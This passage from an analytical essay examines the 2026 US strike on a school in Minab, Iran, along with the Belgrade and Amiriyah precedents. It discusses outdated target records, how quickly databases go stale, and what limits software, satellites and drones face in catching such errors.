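The UN mission's report, published on 17 September, found that the school was the intended point of impact and that the damage didn't come from a stray missile or an attack on the base next door. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission saw no evidence that the school was in military use. It concluded that American forces had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly, which made the strike a war crime.

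The old record may not have been the only cause. The mission reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not verified it adequately. If so, the planners had recent information as well as the old classification, and each may have made the other more convincing. A report that a commander was at the naval base would have seemed to cover the school too if the planners still thought the school was part of the base.

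Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes the mission's reasoning about war crimes. It quotes the mission's warning that its evidence included no American reply to its questions and no full account of the internal inquiry. Just Security had argued earlier that a mistake based on an outdated record would fall well short of the intent that a war-crimes prosecution usually requires, although it thought the strike probably breached the duty to verify the target. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report altogether.

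The Pentagon's own findings remain secret. In July The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike. In October sources told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but that senior Pentagon officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said its investigation was continuing. The House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill would both require the Pentagon to release the report. At the end of November, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon still hadn't disclosed its conclusions, and that families had sued the United States in a Tehran court.

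### What the case shows about people and software

If the usual analysts, lawyers and commanders reviewed the Minab site, human approval failed in what should have been favourable conditions. The target couldn't move, the school had existed openly for about ten years, and American planners could choose when to start the war. Anyone who defends human approval as a safeguard would then have to explain why it failed here.

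A defender can reply that the reviewers had too little time and the wrong information, and that nobody had asked the specialists most likely to notice a school. This is a good reply, but making it means conceding that a reviewer's signature does little by itself. The 2019 note also shows that a person could see the change, but American record-keeping kept this knowledge from the people who needed it.

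Whether software would have done better depends on the data it had. A program that received the building's coordinates and its old classification, and checked only that the file was complete, would have approved the strike. Just Security warns that a system of this kind can give an old mistake a "false aura of analytical confidence". A recognition system given an image from before the separation would also have identified a military compound. That identification would have been correct for the date the satellite took the picture, and a high confidence score would have been justified.

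A current image might not have revealed the mistake either. The naval base was still next door, and a single image tile of the size used in the Missouri search could include part of the base as well as the school. Software that only checked whether a tile showed a naval installation might have correctly detected one. To catch the mistake, it would have had to examine the particular building, or compare the current image with the one used for the original record and flag the new wall dividing the compound.

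Supporters of narrow delegation can fairly say that their rules would have excluded this strike, because a two-storey building in a naval compound isn't a distinctive object like a silo or a large radar. But the case also gives them reason for caution, because recognising a target accurately doesn't prevent a mistaken strike if the records about it are wrong.

The Minab case is a much stronger argument for using software to check target files than for using it to approve attacks. A program that flagged the playground would have given somebody a reason to stop, whereas removing the human approver would not have corrected the record.

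### Belgrade and Amiriyah

American forces have struck the wrong kind of fixed site before, for different reasons. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with guided bombs, killing three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-trading agency. Just Security attributes the error to an outdated map, which is only part of the official explanation.

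George Tenet, then director of the CIA, described the errors to a congressional committee that July. Planners had a street address for the target agency but no coordinates, so they estimated its position from the numbering of nearby streets and picked the wrong building. The databases that should have protected the embassy did not catch the mistake because they still gave its old location, although it had moved in 1996. An intelligence officer doubted that the building was the agency's headquarters and tried unsuccessfully to raise the alarm. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

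Better recognition software would probably have made no difference in Belgrade. The embassy looked like an office building, and Tenet said satellite images showed no flags or other identifying markings. Comparing old and new images would have shown that the building was new, but not that it was an embassy. A machine veto could have stopped the attack if its list of protected places had included the embassy's current address, which any diplomat in the city could have supplied.

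The strike on the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad on 13 February 1991 involved a different mistake. American F-117 aircraft dropped two laser-guided bombs on a reinforced bunker and killed more than 400 civilians sleeping inside. The bunker had been built as an air-raid shelter during the Iran-Iraq War. American planners knew this but had concluded that the Iraqi military now used it as a command post. The Pentagon's 1992 report to Congress on the war maintained that the bunker was a military site and said the planners hadn't known civilians were sheltering there at night. Iraq denied any military use.

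In this case the Americans had updated the record and no longer treated the place as a shelter, because newer evidence had persuaded them that it was used for military purposes. Even if they were right, their evidence left out the hundreds of people who came in the evening and went home in the morning. An updated record can therefore be as dangerous as an old one if the people who update it learn about one use of a building and miss another.

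The errors at Minab, Belgrade and Amiriyah would each have taken a different check to catch. A recent image would probably have been enough to raise doubt about the target in Minab. In Belgrade, the planners needed a current list of embassies. At Amiriyah, only someone who knew how the building was used at night could have corrected them.

### How quickly a database goes out of date

Even a low rate of change makes a neglected database unreliable within a few years. Let *p* be the share of sites that change use each year without a change to the record. If every entry was correct at the start, the share that is wrong after *t* years is:

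1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*

If 1 per cent of sites change use each year, about 6.8 per cent of entries are wrong after seven years, which is roughly the time between the analyst's note about Minab and the strike.

The real rate depends on the type of site, and armed forces don't publish figures for it. A silo is expensive to build and hard to convert, so its rate may be very low. At 0.1 per cent a year, 7 silos in 1,000 would have changed after seven years. Offices and warehouses change owners or tenants much more often. At 3 per cent a year, about 192 entries in 1,000 would be wrong after the same period.

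Most of these errors wouldn't kill civilians. Many of the 68 changed sites would be empty, and some would have a different military use. If civilians now occupied one in ten of them, an attack on all 1,000 sites would hit civilians at about seven. Mistaken attacks on empty sites might never be discovered, because nobody would be there to report them.

Outdated records can cause many more errors than a good recognition system does. Improving the software so that it mislabels 1 structure in 1,000 instead of 10 would prevent nine mistakes. Confirming every site's use halfway through the seven years would leave about 35 wrong entries at the end instead of 68, preventing 33.

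To know how old an entry is, staff need the date when somebody last confirmed the site's use. The date of the last edit can mislead them, because an officer who corrects the spelling of a place name in 2025 may give the entry a new date even though the newest image in the file is from 2014. Software could easily list every target whose supporting evidence is older than a set limit, without having to recognise anything.

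The formula assumes a steady rate of change, which is reasonable in peacetime at best. Even then, a government that closes a branch of its armed forces may empty dozens of bases in a year. In a war, soldiers leave barracks they expect the enemy to bomb, and displaced families look for shelter in any building they can find. An entry an analyst confirmed a week before the fighting began could be wrong by the end of the first day.

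### What change detection can see

Change detection software compares images of the same place taken on different dates. It lines the images up so that each building falls on the same pixels, and corrects for differences in light. A simple program subtracts one image from the other and marks the areas where the difference is large. This produces many false alarms, because longer shadows, snow or a newly ploughed field also change the pixels. Newer programs use a neural network to pick out features such as walls and roofs in both images, and compare those instead. Engineers train the network on pairs of images in which people have marked the changes that matter.

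The Minab school was a good case for this kind of software because the new wall, the public entrances and the pitch were all visible from above. But the software would have needed to compare the latest image with the one analysts had used when they classified the building as military. By 2026 the school had looked much the same for about nine years, so a comparison with an image from 2025 would probably have found no change.

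Change detection can also keep records of a target's surroundings up to date. It can count new houses near an ammunition depot or detect a new road past a radar. This doesn't require knowing what goes on inside the target, and a person can check the findings quickly.

The software finds physical changes, but somebody still has to work out what they mean. A new fence may divide a school from a barracks or protect a new missile store. In an invented example, 68 of 1,000 sites have changed use, and 50 of those look different from above. The software flags 45 of the 50, along with 300 sites that have a new roof or car park but the same use as before. Analysts who review all 345 flagged sites find the 45 wrong records. If each review takes half an hour, 20 analysts can finish in about nine hours.

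The other 655 sites have no flag, but 23 of them (about 3.5 per cent) have changed use. If software could approve attacks on every site without a flag, it would approve attacks on all 23. A more sensitive detector would find few of them, because most of the changes would have left nothing to see. A commander could easily mistake the lack of a warning for proof that the record was right, like the staff in Minab who expected Maven to flag any problem.

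Many changes of use leave no visible trace. A headquarters can move out and leave its aerials on the roof, and a charity can rent the ground floor of a building that once housed an intelligence service. Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud, but they can't show who works in an office. Other sources may reveal these changes. The Minab school had been online for years and appeared in public mapping data, so someone could have found it by searching maps and websites, without analysing any images. The language-model check that benvanroo proposes would draw on sources like these.

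These sources also have gaps. A shelter that opened yesterday won't be on a map, and small clinics may have no website. Amnesty International mentions an internet blackout in Iran in the days after the strike, which would have cut off new posts and phone data when people were moving. So while finding a school is strong evidence against attacking, finding nothing is much weaker evidence for it.

### Who is there at a given hour

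Even a correct, recent record of a building's use doesn't show who is inside. A school that has lessons for five hours a day, five days a week, 35 weeks a year is in session for 875 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 10 per cent. If it has 250 pupils, it contains 25 children on average, but that average is useless for estimating the harm from an attack, because at any given moment the building contains either about 250 children or almost none.

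The best time to attack also differs from place to place. A planner might decide to strike fixed sites only at night, when office workers and pupils have gone home. In Minab, an attack at three in the morning would probably have destroyed an empty school, but the attack at Amiriyah came before dawn, when the shelter was full.

Satellite images show these daily patterns poorly. Many camera satellites pass over a place at about the same local time, often in the middle of the morning, and they can't photograph an unlit building at night. A year of daytime images of the Amiriyah shelter might have shown almost nobody. Images can also miss the pupils at a school. If they are outdoors for a tenth of the school day, an image from a random moment in that day has a 90 per cent chance of missing them. If the satellite always passes at half past ten and the break starts at eleven, repeated images will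 keep missing them.

A drone that watches a site for several days can record when people come and go. Software suits this work because it can count arrivals for a week without getting tired. But it can count only the people the drone sees, and may miss those who arrived before the drone and stayed indoors. The war may also change the pattern, for example if a school closes or a family that used to leave each morning becomes too frightened to go out.

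In Minab, the people at risk changed during the attack. According to Just Security, after the first missile the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile then hit that room. Nobody could have put this in a target file beforehand. A person or program with a live view of the school might have seen children or parents outside after the first explosion, and could have called off the second missile if there was still time to divert it. Just Security asks whether anybody reassessed the target between the strikes or whether the missiles followed instructions set before launch, and the Pentagon hasn't answered.
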